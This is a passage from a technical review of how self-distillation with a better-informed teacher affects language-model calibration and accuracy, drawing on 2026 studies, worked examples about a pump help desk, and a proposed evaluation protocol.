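The closest thing to a replication comes from the same laboratory, Salesforce AI Research. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with SDPO on the same two tasks, with three runs per setting. They measured confidence differently, by separately prompting the model after each answer to predict whether the answer was correct, incorrect or uncertain. Of the chemistry answers it predicted to be correct, 75.3% were wrong at the start of training and 34.2% at the end. On tool use, the share fell from 77.7% to 40.7%.

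This agrees with the earlier finding that students become less overconfident on the task they train for, and again the main reason seems to be higher accuracy. On chemistry, the model's predictions disagreed with the outcome 70.9% of the time at the start and 35.2% at the end. The paper reports that the model rarely doubted a right answer. If so, these rates imply that it predicted success for roughly nine answers in ten, or more, both before and after training. It made fewer mistakes, but there is little sign that it got better at noticing them. (The tool-use figures are hard to compare with the earlier study, where the original Olmo got more than half of the questions right.)

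*Prospective Hindsight* also reports a case where the main problem was underconfidence. Olmo discussed school mathematics with a simulated user who objected to replies that sounded like a chatbot's. The teacher saw a hint drawn from the user's next message, and a copy of Olmo judged each reply. Under distillation, 27.9% of turns had a reply that the student doubted but the judge accepted, while only 4 to 5% had one that the student was confident in but the judge rejected. These runs used the paper's own corrective weighting, and the judge was no more capable than the student. Still, a better-informed teacher may not always produce an overconfident student.

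Studies of other kinds of distillation show that calibration can worsen when confidence rises without accuracy. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) compares small GPT-2 students trained under six settings to follow instructions. Their ECE rose steadily with their average confidence, from 0.22 at a confidence of 0.67 to 0.34 at 0.79. Confidence minus ECE is 0.45 in both cases, as expected if the students were about equally accurate and all the extra confidence was unjustified. These students' teachers had no privileged information. Cao and colleagues compared the calibration of students trained with different losses, but did not compare it with that of the students' starting model.

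The before-and-after evidence therefore comes from one laboratory and two tasks. Apart from the comparison of sizes, it covers two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *The Illusion of Certainty* measured only stated confidence, so it can't show whether the students' token probabilities were also overconfident.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. That may have helped to narrow the gap, because privileged information can make thinking models less accurate. Robert and Qader describe experiments in which it lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) summarises work in which the harm was greater when the teacher saw a full solution than when it saw only the final answer, and such teachers discouraged students from reconsidering. If a model's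 accuracy fell by 17%, from 60% to about 50%, its gap would widen by about 10 points even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

Accuracy does not always fall. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to train the thinking model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions, its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%. They did not report its confidence.

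## Is the missing information really the cause?

The students in these measurements had better-informed teachers and were overconfident, but these models were already overconfident by 32 to 59 points before training. The missing information caused the overconfidence only if the same student would have been better calibrated with a teacher that knew no more than the student did. The evidence is mostly indirect, and some of it suggests other causes.

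### The teacher's higher success rate

The theoretical case rests on Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues, about privileged information that developers choose because it helps the teacher. Let D be the distribution of such information in training. As before, μ_T is the probability of a right answer with that information and μ is the student's own. The proposition assumes that for every question x

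E[μ_T(x, Z)] ≥ μ(x), with Z drawn from D

and that the inequality is strict for some share of the questions. Averaging over questions then gives

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0

A student that adopts the teacher's success rate as its confidence will be overconfident by this difference.

The conclusion is little more than the assumption averaged over questions, so the argument depends on whether the assumption holds and whether students adopt the teacher's success rate. The assumption is safe. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 mathematics problems. It got 30% right unaided and 98% right with a full solution in its prompt. A student that adopted the informed model's success rate as its confidence would be overconfident by 68 percentage points.

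The proof does not establish the other step, because Zhang and colleagues call the teacher's success rate the student's "implicit target" without deriving this from the training loss. A teacher that has the solution could instead check the student's answers against it, as the pump teacher did with its database, and the student's average stated confidence would then match the student's accuracy. So the same information can cause overconfidence or correct it, depending on whether the teacher's figure describes the teacher's chance of being right or the student's.

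The claim is also hard to test on models whose confidence is already near the top of the scale, as Qwen3-8B's was on tool use, because a student that had adopted its teacher's confidence would look much like one that had kept its own.

### Fewer words of doubt

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that information changes how a model writes. They used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose problems that it solved between an eighth and a half of the time. They varied what the prompt contained and counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table divides these counts by answer length.

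| What the model saw besides the problem | Answers right | Mean length in tokens | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

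When the model had the full solution, it wrote about a twentieth as many doubt words. But its answers were also a seventh as long, so the number of doubt words per 1,000 tokens fell only by a factor of three.

Giving the model the solution without the reasoning behind it raised accuracy from 30% to 78%, yet the model wrote nearly as many doubt words as it did with no help. This counts against the view that knowing the answer removes doubt. Doubt largely disappeared only when the prompt contained reasoning that the model could follow. Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by ranking the four contexts according to how much information they carry about the right answer, but the inequalities they cite don't determine the order of the middle two.

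They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. The answers written with the solution in view also lowered its accuracy on MATH500, a much easier test, from 92.2% to 65.5%. If the model's stated confidence had stayed the same, its overconfidence gap on AIME 2024 would have widened by about 35 points.

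Wrong answers in the training data can't explain this loss, because there were none, but answer length might. The guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, and a model that learns to stop early has less room to find its mistakes. Training on short unguided answers would have separated the effect of length from that of the missing information, but the researchers did not try this.

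A similar pattern appeared with SDPO, the on-policy method that usually shows the teacher a successful attempt. When the teacher saw a full solution, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. The losses were smaller when the reasoning was removed from the solution. The starting model, the frozen teacher and the training method were the same in both cases, so this is fairly good evidence that what the teacher sees affects how well the student reasons.

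To test whether losing doubt words does harm by itself, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, which has no informed teacher, and penalised the ten words even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is evidence that suppressing doubt lowers accuracy. The test doesn't isolate doubt completely, because "wait" and "check" often begin a correction, so the penalty also discourages corrections.

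Another of their tests suggests that wording is only part of the problem. They asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as it could, which raised its doubt words from 4.7 to about 10 per 1,000 tokens, more than halfway back to the unguided rate. Students trained with this prompt still lost much of their accuracy.

SDPO affected the models' probabilities differently. It lowered the average token entropy of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 0.378 to 0.248, but barely changed that of Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, which went from 0.100 to 0.099. GRPO raised the entropy of both.

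These experiments all measured wording, entropy or accuracy, not calibration. Less hedging is appropriate when a model is right 98% of the time. The results still help explain why the overconfidence gap narrowed in the chemistry measurements. The chemistry questions come in only six main types, and on them SDPO makes answers both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO hurt performance when the training problems were numerous and varied and the test problems were new. A student trained on such problems could well become more overconfident simply because it gets more answers wrong.

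### Training without an informed teacher

If an informed teacher causes the overconfidence, training without one should mostly avoid it. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models with GRPO, which samples several attempts at each question and makes the successful ones more likely, without showing any model a solution. The expected calibration error (ECE) was close to that of SDPO.

| Test and model | ECE before training | ECE after GRPO | ECE after SDPO | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after SDPO |
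|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.169 | 0.157 | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | 0.492 | 0.353 | 0.286 | 59.7% | 63.0% |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | 0.324 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Tool use, Olmo-3-7B | 0.367 | 0.286 | 0.314 | 68.4% | 68.0% |

SDPO had the lower calibration error in three of the four comparisons. The differences are small, and its largest lead, for Olmo on chemistry, depends on an ECE that is inconsistent with the reported gap of 31.9 points. If the gap is right, the lead is at most about half as large. Either way, these comparisons show no sign that an informed teacher made calibration worse.

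One could reply that the two methods reach the same result by different routes, with SDPO copying a teacher's certainty and GRPO rewarding bold answers. But GRPO does not directly reward a higher confidence figure. Suppose a reply consists of an answer a followed by a confidence figure c. GRPO gives the whole reply a weight A, which is positive if the answer did better than the other attempts and negative if it did worse. The average push on the figure after a given answer is

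A(a) Σ s(c | x, a) ∇ log s(c | x, a) = A(a) ∇ Σ s(c | x, a) = 0

where the sums run over the possible figures and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The result is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Whether the answer is right does not depend on the figure written after it, so on average GRPO favours no figure over another.

Average confidence can still rise indirectly. GRPO makes successful answers more common, and if the model already tends to state higher confidence after such answers, it will do so more often. Training that changes the answers can also change the stated confidence, because both depend on the same weights.

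Something like this seems to have happened to Olmo on chemistry, where GRPO appears to have raised mean confidence about as much as SDPO did, but without privileged information. SDPO raised it from 0.831 to 0.949. Zhang and colleagues do not report the figure after GRPO, but it can be at most 0.95, the sum of accuracy and ECE, and should be close to that if nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence.

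The results for Qwen3-8B are some evidence in the other direction. After SDFT, which shows the teacher an expert's demonstration, the model's mean confidence on chemistry was 0.972. After GRPO, it was at most 0.914, even though the model was right much more often. But the teacher's prompt is a simpler explanation for this difference than the teacher's knowledge.

### The figure in the teacher's prompt

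The demonstration in the SDFT prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher may favour that figure either because it has the answer or because the figure appears in its prompt.

Deleting the line would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no run without it. Their corrective method comes closest to that test. It replaces the figure in the teacher's prompt and in the student's reply with the student's measured success rate, and leaves the rest of the demonstration unchanged. With this method, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on chemistry ended at 0.382 instead of 0.972, with almost the same accuracy (50.0% and 49.1%).

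This shows that a teacher can see the whole solution without making its student state high confidence. But because the method replaces one confidence figure with another, it does not show what the teacher would do with no figure to copy. The teacher may copy whatever figure it finds, which would explain the effects of both the high figure and the low one.

SDPO is a partial check because the figure in its prompt comes from the student. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, it is 0.8. Olmo's confidence on chemistry still rose more under SDPO than under SDFT, where it reached only 0.882, so confidence can rise without a fixed 1.0 in the prompt.

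But copying could raise confidence under SDPO too, because the teacher copies figures only from successful attempts. Suppose a student states 0.9 on half of its attempts and is right on 60% of them, and states 0.7 on the other half and is right on 40%. Its average confidence is 0.80 over all attempts but 0.82 over the successful ones. A teacher that copies from the successful attempts raises the student's confidence slightly, and the next round starts from the higher level. The increase comes from the developer's selection of helpful material, much as in Proposition 3, but here the teacher doesn't have to understand the solution.

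### Wrong solutions and solutions to other problems

Several studies from 2026 test the role of information in another way, by giving the teacher a text that looks like privileged information but is of little or no use. They measure accuracy, not confidence, but they show how much of what a student learns depends on the teacher knowing the answer.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, showed the teacher a different problem with its solution. They told the teacher in the prompt that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the problem at hand. They kept the student's task and the training loss the same as in ordinary self-distillation. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics competitions.

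| Student | Before training | Teacher saw this problem's solution | Teacher saw another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The other problem's solution worked at least as well for all three students, and 10 points better for the largest. Some kinds of text did not work. When the teacher's prompt contained worked physics problems, many of the student's answers repeated endlessly. When it contained only the right answer without reasoning, Qwen3-4B ended slightly below its starting score.

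Giving the teacher wrong solutions can improve the student as much as giving it right ones. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, the teacher is given a larger model's attempt at the same problem. Qwen3-4B gained 1.95 points on mathematics whether these attempts were right or wrong. On problems with images, a related model gained 3.7 points from right attempts and 3.0 from wrong ones. The student's own attempts helped less, so the larger model's reasoning seems to matter more than its final answer.

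The paper also uses cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) to compare the directions in which different contexts push the student's probabilities. On text problems, two solutions to the same problem had a similarity of 0.89 when both were right and 0.86 when one was wrong. A right solution and a solution to a different problem still had a similarity of 0.63. Changing only the final answer in a solution made almost no difference (0.99). The larger model had solved every one of these problems at least once, so the wrong attempts were probably near misses that still contained a good deal of useful information.

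These results warrant caution because they come mainly from Qwen models. Robert and Qader note that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect that other researchers did not find in Llama or OLMo. Robert and Qader therefore ask for comparisons with empty or random context and for replication outside the Qwen family.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) provide both kinds of check in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They prepared six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning, and compared teachers that saw these with a teacher that saw no solution. The teacher without a solution could still differ from its student, because it ran in thinking mode and the student did not. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when its teacher saw no solution and 1.7 when its teacher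 saw the answer to a different problem. The best version, a polished solution, produced a gain of 3.1 points, but its advantage over no solution was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, did benefit from the information. Halfway through training, the student had gained 2.0 points more when its teacher saw the full record of the reasoning than when its teacher saw no solution. By the end, all the SmolLM3 students compared were less accurate than at the start, though the one whose teacher saw the full record had lost the least. The right amount of information may also vary. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with the bare answer and with more abstract hints, such as the name of a strategy, and found that the best choice depended on the student's size and the task.

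Zhang, Chow and colleagues also found that all six versions of the solution lowered the teacher's average log-probability for words of doubt, such as "wait", where the student had used them. This happened both in settings where students later improved and in settings where they got worse. Weakening the training loss on these words hardly changed how often students used them. These results count against suppressed doubt as a general explanation for lost accuracy, although the training covered only the opening of long answers.

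The log-probabilities also overstate how much doubt the teacher removes. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.9 when shown one solution and 0.1 when shown another. The teacher's average probability is also 0.5, but its average log-probability is −1.20, compared with the student's −0.69. A student trained on both cases with forward KL would still give "wait" a probability of 0.5.

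These studies suggest that much of what students learn is a way of working that the teacher adopts when its prompt contains a worked example or when it can reason for longer. Students may therefore learn less unfounded certainty than the theory predicts, because what they learn depends less on information that only the teacher has. Alternatively, the teacher may express more confidence whenever its prompt contains a finished solution, even an irrelevant one, and students may learn to do the same. Proposition 3 could not explain this overconfidence, because a solution to another problem need not make the teacher more accurate.

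Accuracy cannot show which explanation is true. Some of these experiments also could not have affected a confidence figure at the end of a reply. In the study with wrong solutions, training covered only the first 1,024 tokens, and 69% of the student's attempts reached that limit before stating an answer.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would keep the answers fixed and vary only whether the teacher has the relevant document when it estimates its confidence. The teacher first answers every question with the document in its prompt. Then, with its weights frozen, it estimates how likely each answer is to be right, once with the document in its prompt and once without it. Neither prompt contains an earlier confidence estimate, and the answers contain no wording that shows how certain the teacher was. One student trains on the answers and the estimates made with the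 document, and another trains on the same answers and the estimates made without it.

For the pump help desk, the informed teacher would write "98% sure" after every answer. The uninformed teacher, if calibrated, would write about "60% sure" after a yes and "40% sure" after a no. If the students sample their answers, the informed teacher's student would have an overconfidence gap of 46 points, and the uninformed teacher's student would have a gap of zero. A real teacher would probably be overconfident even without the document, and its student would copy that. The difference between the two students' gaps would still measure the effect of the missing information.

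Training two more students could test the other explanations. Both would train on the same answers, but with confidence estimates from a teacher whose prompt contained something else.

| What the teacher sees when it estimates its confidence | What the student's overconfidence would include |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | Habits the model already had |
| Also the relevant document | Those habits and the effect of the missing information |
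| Also an unrelated document of the same length | Those habits and the effect of having any document in the prompt |
| Also an example ending in "Confidence: 1.0" | Those habits and the effect of copying the figure |

The same comparison would work for on-policy distillation if the teacher scored identical student replies with each kind of prompt and the loss covered the confidence figure. None of the studies described here did this. The test set would also need to be much larger than the 68 or so tool-use questions of Zhang and colleagues. If only one of the two students is right on a quarter of the questions, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between their gaps takes roughly 800 questions.

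## Does it matter whether the teacher had documents, tools or more time to think?

It matters because training can close some information gaps but not others. The pump student can't work out when a pump was sold, however long it thinks. But suppose a customer writes that a pump has run 11 hours every weekday for 70 weeks, and that its warranty covers 4,000 running hours. The pump has run 3,850 hours, so it is still under warranty. A teacher that took the time to multiply had only the facts in the message, so a student could learn to do the same.

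### Missing facts and missing computation

If a fact is missing, such as a pump's date of sale, the right confidence stays at 59.6% no matter how much the student trains on other pumps.

If the answer follows from the question, a perfect reasoner would give the right answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. A real student still has to base its confidence on how often it is right. If it quickly answers questions about running hours and gets 75% of them right, it should be 75% confident in those answers. Better training or more time to think could raise both its accuracy and the confidence it should have.

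The first proposition of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the privileged information reveals something about correctness that the question does not. This assumption fails if every mathematics problem comes with one reference solution, because the problem determines which solution the teacher sees. The teacher's success rate then depends only on the question, although the student may be unable to compute it. The proposition therefore fits documents better than worked solutions.

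Averaging also works differently. The soft-label student learned to be unsure about the pumps because the same question had conflicting labels. A question about running hours has the same label every time, so a student that memorises the label learns to be certain. It learns to be unsure only if it treats many such questions alike and their answers differ.

Some facts fall between the two cases because a model has stored them but cannot easily recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25 to 33%. With thinking, models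 recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

A teacher that looks up a well-known fact may therefore have little advantage over a student with time to think. But thinking about a half-remembered fact is risky, because the model may invent other facts along the way. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's final answer was more likely to be wrong when this happened.

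### Storing the teacher's documents

A student can learn the contents of its teacher's documents. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They generated questions and answers from the articles, which came to about 200,000 tokens. With SDFT, only the teacher had text to consult.

| Model | Every detail right | Right on indirect questions |
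|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

Indirect questions depend on the articles but don't name an event in them. One example is "Which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025?" After SDFT, the student answered these questions from memory almost as well as the original model did when given the article. The student would be justified in being about 90% confident on them, because it has now learned the facts.

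The researchers did not measure confidence or ask about disasters that the articles left out. Suppose the student states 95% confidence in every answer about a recent disaster, and half of the questions concern disasters it was not trained on. If it gets none of those right but answers 89% of the other questions correctly, its overconfidence gap is 95 points on the disasters it was not trained on and 6 points on the rest.

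There is some evidence that models become too confident about facts they never saw. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes an experiment on biographies of invented people. For a person who is not in the training data, a model can do no better than give each possible birthplace a probability equal to its overall frequency. The paper reports that models instead made confident, wrong predictions about such people, starting just as they learned the facts about the people in the training data. They were still less confident about unseen people than about people they had trained on, so their probabilities carried some information about what they knew.

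A model's stated confidence may be only weakly related to whether it knows a particular fact. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's stated confidence correlated more with how famous the subject was (0.31) than with whether the model knew the fact (0.21). For Claude, both correlations were about 0.39. Among obscure subjects, knowing the particular fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence across models. A student that has learned about one little-known flood may well sound just as sure about another it has not learned about.

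### New facts and old ones

Learning new facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to the model. They counted an answer as new if the model never produced it in 170 attempts.

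The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, so stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the new facts, avoided most of the harm. After 50 passes, a model trained only on new facts got 55.8% right on test questions that the original model had reliably answered, down from 95.6% at the point where training could have stopped early. A model trained for 50 passes on familiar facts scored 98.4%.

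If the first model's confidence had stayed the same, its gap on these questions would have widened by about 40 points between the early stop and the end. A teacher's documents can therefore harm calibration on questions that can be answered without them.

One explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises an analysis consistent with this, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training data gave to unfamiliar examples. If those answers all came from a teacher with documents and ended in "98% sure", the student would presumably write "98% sure" about anything unfamiliar.

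*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) points to a different cause for the lost facts. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After the model learned a million new places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen 39 points from its peak. With codes it fell by at most 4 points, however many places the model learned. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so they conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones.

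They measured lost facts and not confidence, so the student might still learn to sound sure about places it has never come across. But the loss itself is largely avoidable. In an experiment with real facts, accuracy on familiar facts fell from 93% to 78% under ordinary fine-tuning. It fell by only about 2 points when the researchers also penalised the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. (They call this self-distillation, but the teacher is an earlier copy of the model with no extra information.)

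The problem also extends beyond short factual answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found more false statements in long-form writing and after training on instruction data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence directly on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, compared with 9.1 points when the learning rate was adapted to the loss. Neither result involves a better-informed teacher, but students trained on such a teacher's texts go through the same kind of fine-tuning.

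### Search tools and code

A search engine supplies facts, while a code interpreter does calculations that the model could in principle do itself. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how each tool affects the confidence of the model using it, which is the confidence a student would copy.

The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one told in its prompt how to use a tool, and one trained with reinforcement learning to use it. The table gives each version's accuracy, followed by its mean stated confidence on the questions all three got wrong.

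| Test and tool | Accuracy: no tool, prompted, trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool, prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 0.879, 0.901, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 0.859, 0.911, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 0.968, 0.915, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 0.968, 0.904, 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 0.971, 0.913, 0.890 |

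Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, and code made it less confident in them. The differences between the version without tools and the trained version were statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools' feedback explains this difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search usually returns something, relevant or not, and the model treats the results as support for its answer. They did not test this explanation. They also used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject may account for part of the difference. Even with code, the trained model was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.692 on AIME 2024.

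The search model's confidence seems to have depended very little on how good the search was. On a set of short factual questions, the trained model was right 34.8% of the time when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.610, and 76.2% of the time when it searched the live web, with an ECE of 0.213. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 0.96 with Wikipedia and 0.97 with the live web.

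On Natural Questions, the trained model's accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of about 0.96. Suppose a student distilled from it learns to state that confidence but has no search tool, and is right 15.5% of the time, as the original model was. The student's confidence would exceed its accuracy by 80 points, with 53 coming from the teacher's own overconfidence and 28 from losing the tool (the parts are rounded). Removing the information gap would therefore leave most of the overconfidence, at least with a teacher this poorly calibrated.

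A student could reduce the 28 points by memorising what the searches found, but some tool results go out of date, unlike the student's skill at arithmetic. Suppose a student learns from a stock database which spare parts are available, and 5% of the entries change permanently each month. If 98% of the student's answers were right at first, only 53% would be right a year later, but its stated confidence would still be 98%.

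A teacher that already has a fact may also discourage the student from looking it up. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examined 396 searches that had helped a student answer correctly. Adding the relevant fact to the teacher's prompt lowered the teacher's score for 251 of them.

### Longer reasoning

Training can close much of a computation gap if the student also has time to reason. The students Zeng and colleagues tested nearly matched R1 in mathematics but not on factual questions.

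Giving the teacher a finished solution can undo this benefit. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models by self-distillation, with a full solution in each teacher's prompt. They trained on at most 4,096 tokens of each attempt, then tested the students on three mathematics competitions with a limit of 38,912 tokens.

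All five models became less accurate. Accuracy for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. OLMo-7B-Think had the smallest drop, from 61.2% to 60.4%. Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B separated the effect of the solution from that of the training method.

| Teacher of Qwen3-1.7B | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2% |
| A copy of itself, with the solution | 30.8% |
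| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |

The two runs with the larger teacher differ only in whether the teacher was given the solution, which is good evidence that the solution caused the harm. The harm also depended on the student's attempts. When Qwen3-4B's training attempts contained no long reasoning, its accuracy barely changed, from 59.1% before training to 59.0% after.

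The loss appeared only when students had a high token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they wrote much shorter answers than the original models and lost their advantage. The teacher also wrote short answers when it had the solution, and they were usually right. The students had learned to stop early too, but they didn't have the solution that made this safe for the teacher.

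Kaur and colleagues looked for a cause at points where the reasoning could branch. They called a position a fork if the teacher gave its most likely next token a probability below 0.25, and a lock if that probability was above 0.65. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher saw the full solution, and the share of locks rose from 69% to 77%. For an instruction-tuned model of the same size, both shares barely changed.

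Fewer forks could affect calibration as well as accuracy. If a student explores fewer routes, its repeated attempts will tend to agree more, so its answer frequency rises even when the shared answer is wrong. This is a prediction, because the researchers did not measure confidence. They also say their results don't establish that losing forks made the student less accurate.

A later experiment, in *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the cause. It changed the teacher's internal activations during training, without changing the student's, so that the teacher referred to the solution less and was more inclined to reconsider its steps. The student was more accurate than under ordinary self-distillation and reconsidered its steps as often as the original model did. Unlike students trained the ordinary way, it did not refer to an unseen solution more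 often than the original model did. So a teacher with a solution does less harm if it behaves as though it still had to work the problem out. The experiment changed both behaviours together, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

The content of a solution clearly gives the teacher an advantage that the student lacks. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to continue from attempts that had gone wrong. It reached the right answer 37% of the time unaided, 77% when given the solution and 32% when given an unrelated text. A student that copied the informed teacher's confidence would start out overconfident by 40 percentage points. Unlike the student without a sales database, however, it might later justify some of that confidence by getting better at mathematics.

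### Distilling a team into one model

A teacher can also gain thinking time by splitting a problem among several copies of a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that does this, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer without the intermediate steps. The next round uses copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions.

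The team's advantage over the fast model is extra computation, so the fast model can in principle learn to match the team. But the final answers need not be checked externally, and each team relies on what the fast model learned in the previous round. If the fast model copies the team's confidence without its accuracy, the next team starts from false premises that the fast model rated as nearly certain.

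Suppose a factory asks whether all four of its pumps are under warranty, and the team gives one pump to each of four copies of the pump student. Each copy answers "Yes, 98% sure", but each is right only 59.6% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two figures for the combined answer are

stated confidence: 0.98⁴ = 0.92

chance of being right: 0.596⁴ = 0.13

The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 38 points for a single pump to 80 points for the factory. If the next model learns to answer the factory's question directly, it will state 92% confidence. A team of four such models, answering for a company with four factories, would then give 72% confidence that all sixteen pumps were under warranty and be right about once in 4,000 times.

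If each copy had stated 59.6%, the team would have arrived at 13%, which is correct. The conclusion would be no more accurate, but the team would know not to rely on it.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. If all four pumps came in one delivery, they share a date of sale, so the four answers are right or wrong together. The conclusion is then right 59.6% of the time, and the gap is much smaller. The calculation also assumes that the conclusion needs every sub-answer, but a team can instead put the same question to several copies and take a vote.

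Whether a vote helps depends on why the copies make mistakes. If each copy is right 59.6% of the time because the copies make arithmetic errors independently of each other, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time. If they all lack the date of sale, the team will see all five say yes, each 98% sure, but the majority will still be right only 59.6% of the time.

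## How can a student be tested where the teacher needed extra information?

The help desk's teacher can explain how to fit a pump's filter without consulting its sales database. It needs the database only for questions such as whether a pump is still under warranty. Finding out whether a student has learned to be certain without grounds requires testing it separately on the questions where the teacher needed extra information.

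No published evaluation appears to split a student's calibration in this way. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reviewed 120 papers and found none that measured how well distilled agents judge their chances of completing their tasks. The protocol below is therefore a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately.

### A protocol

The first step is to measure how much each question depends on the privileged information. One asks the teacher the question several times with the information in its prompt and several times without it. The dependence is

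D = share of right answers with the information − share of right answers without it

If the teacher is right in 15 of 16 attempts with a document and in 5 of 16 without it, D is 0.63. With so few attempts, the standard error of D can be as large as 0.18, so two or three broad groups of questions are enough.

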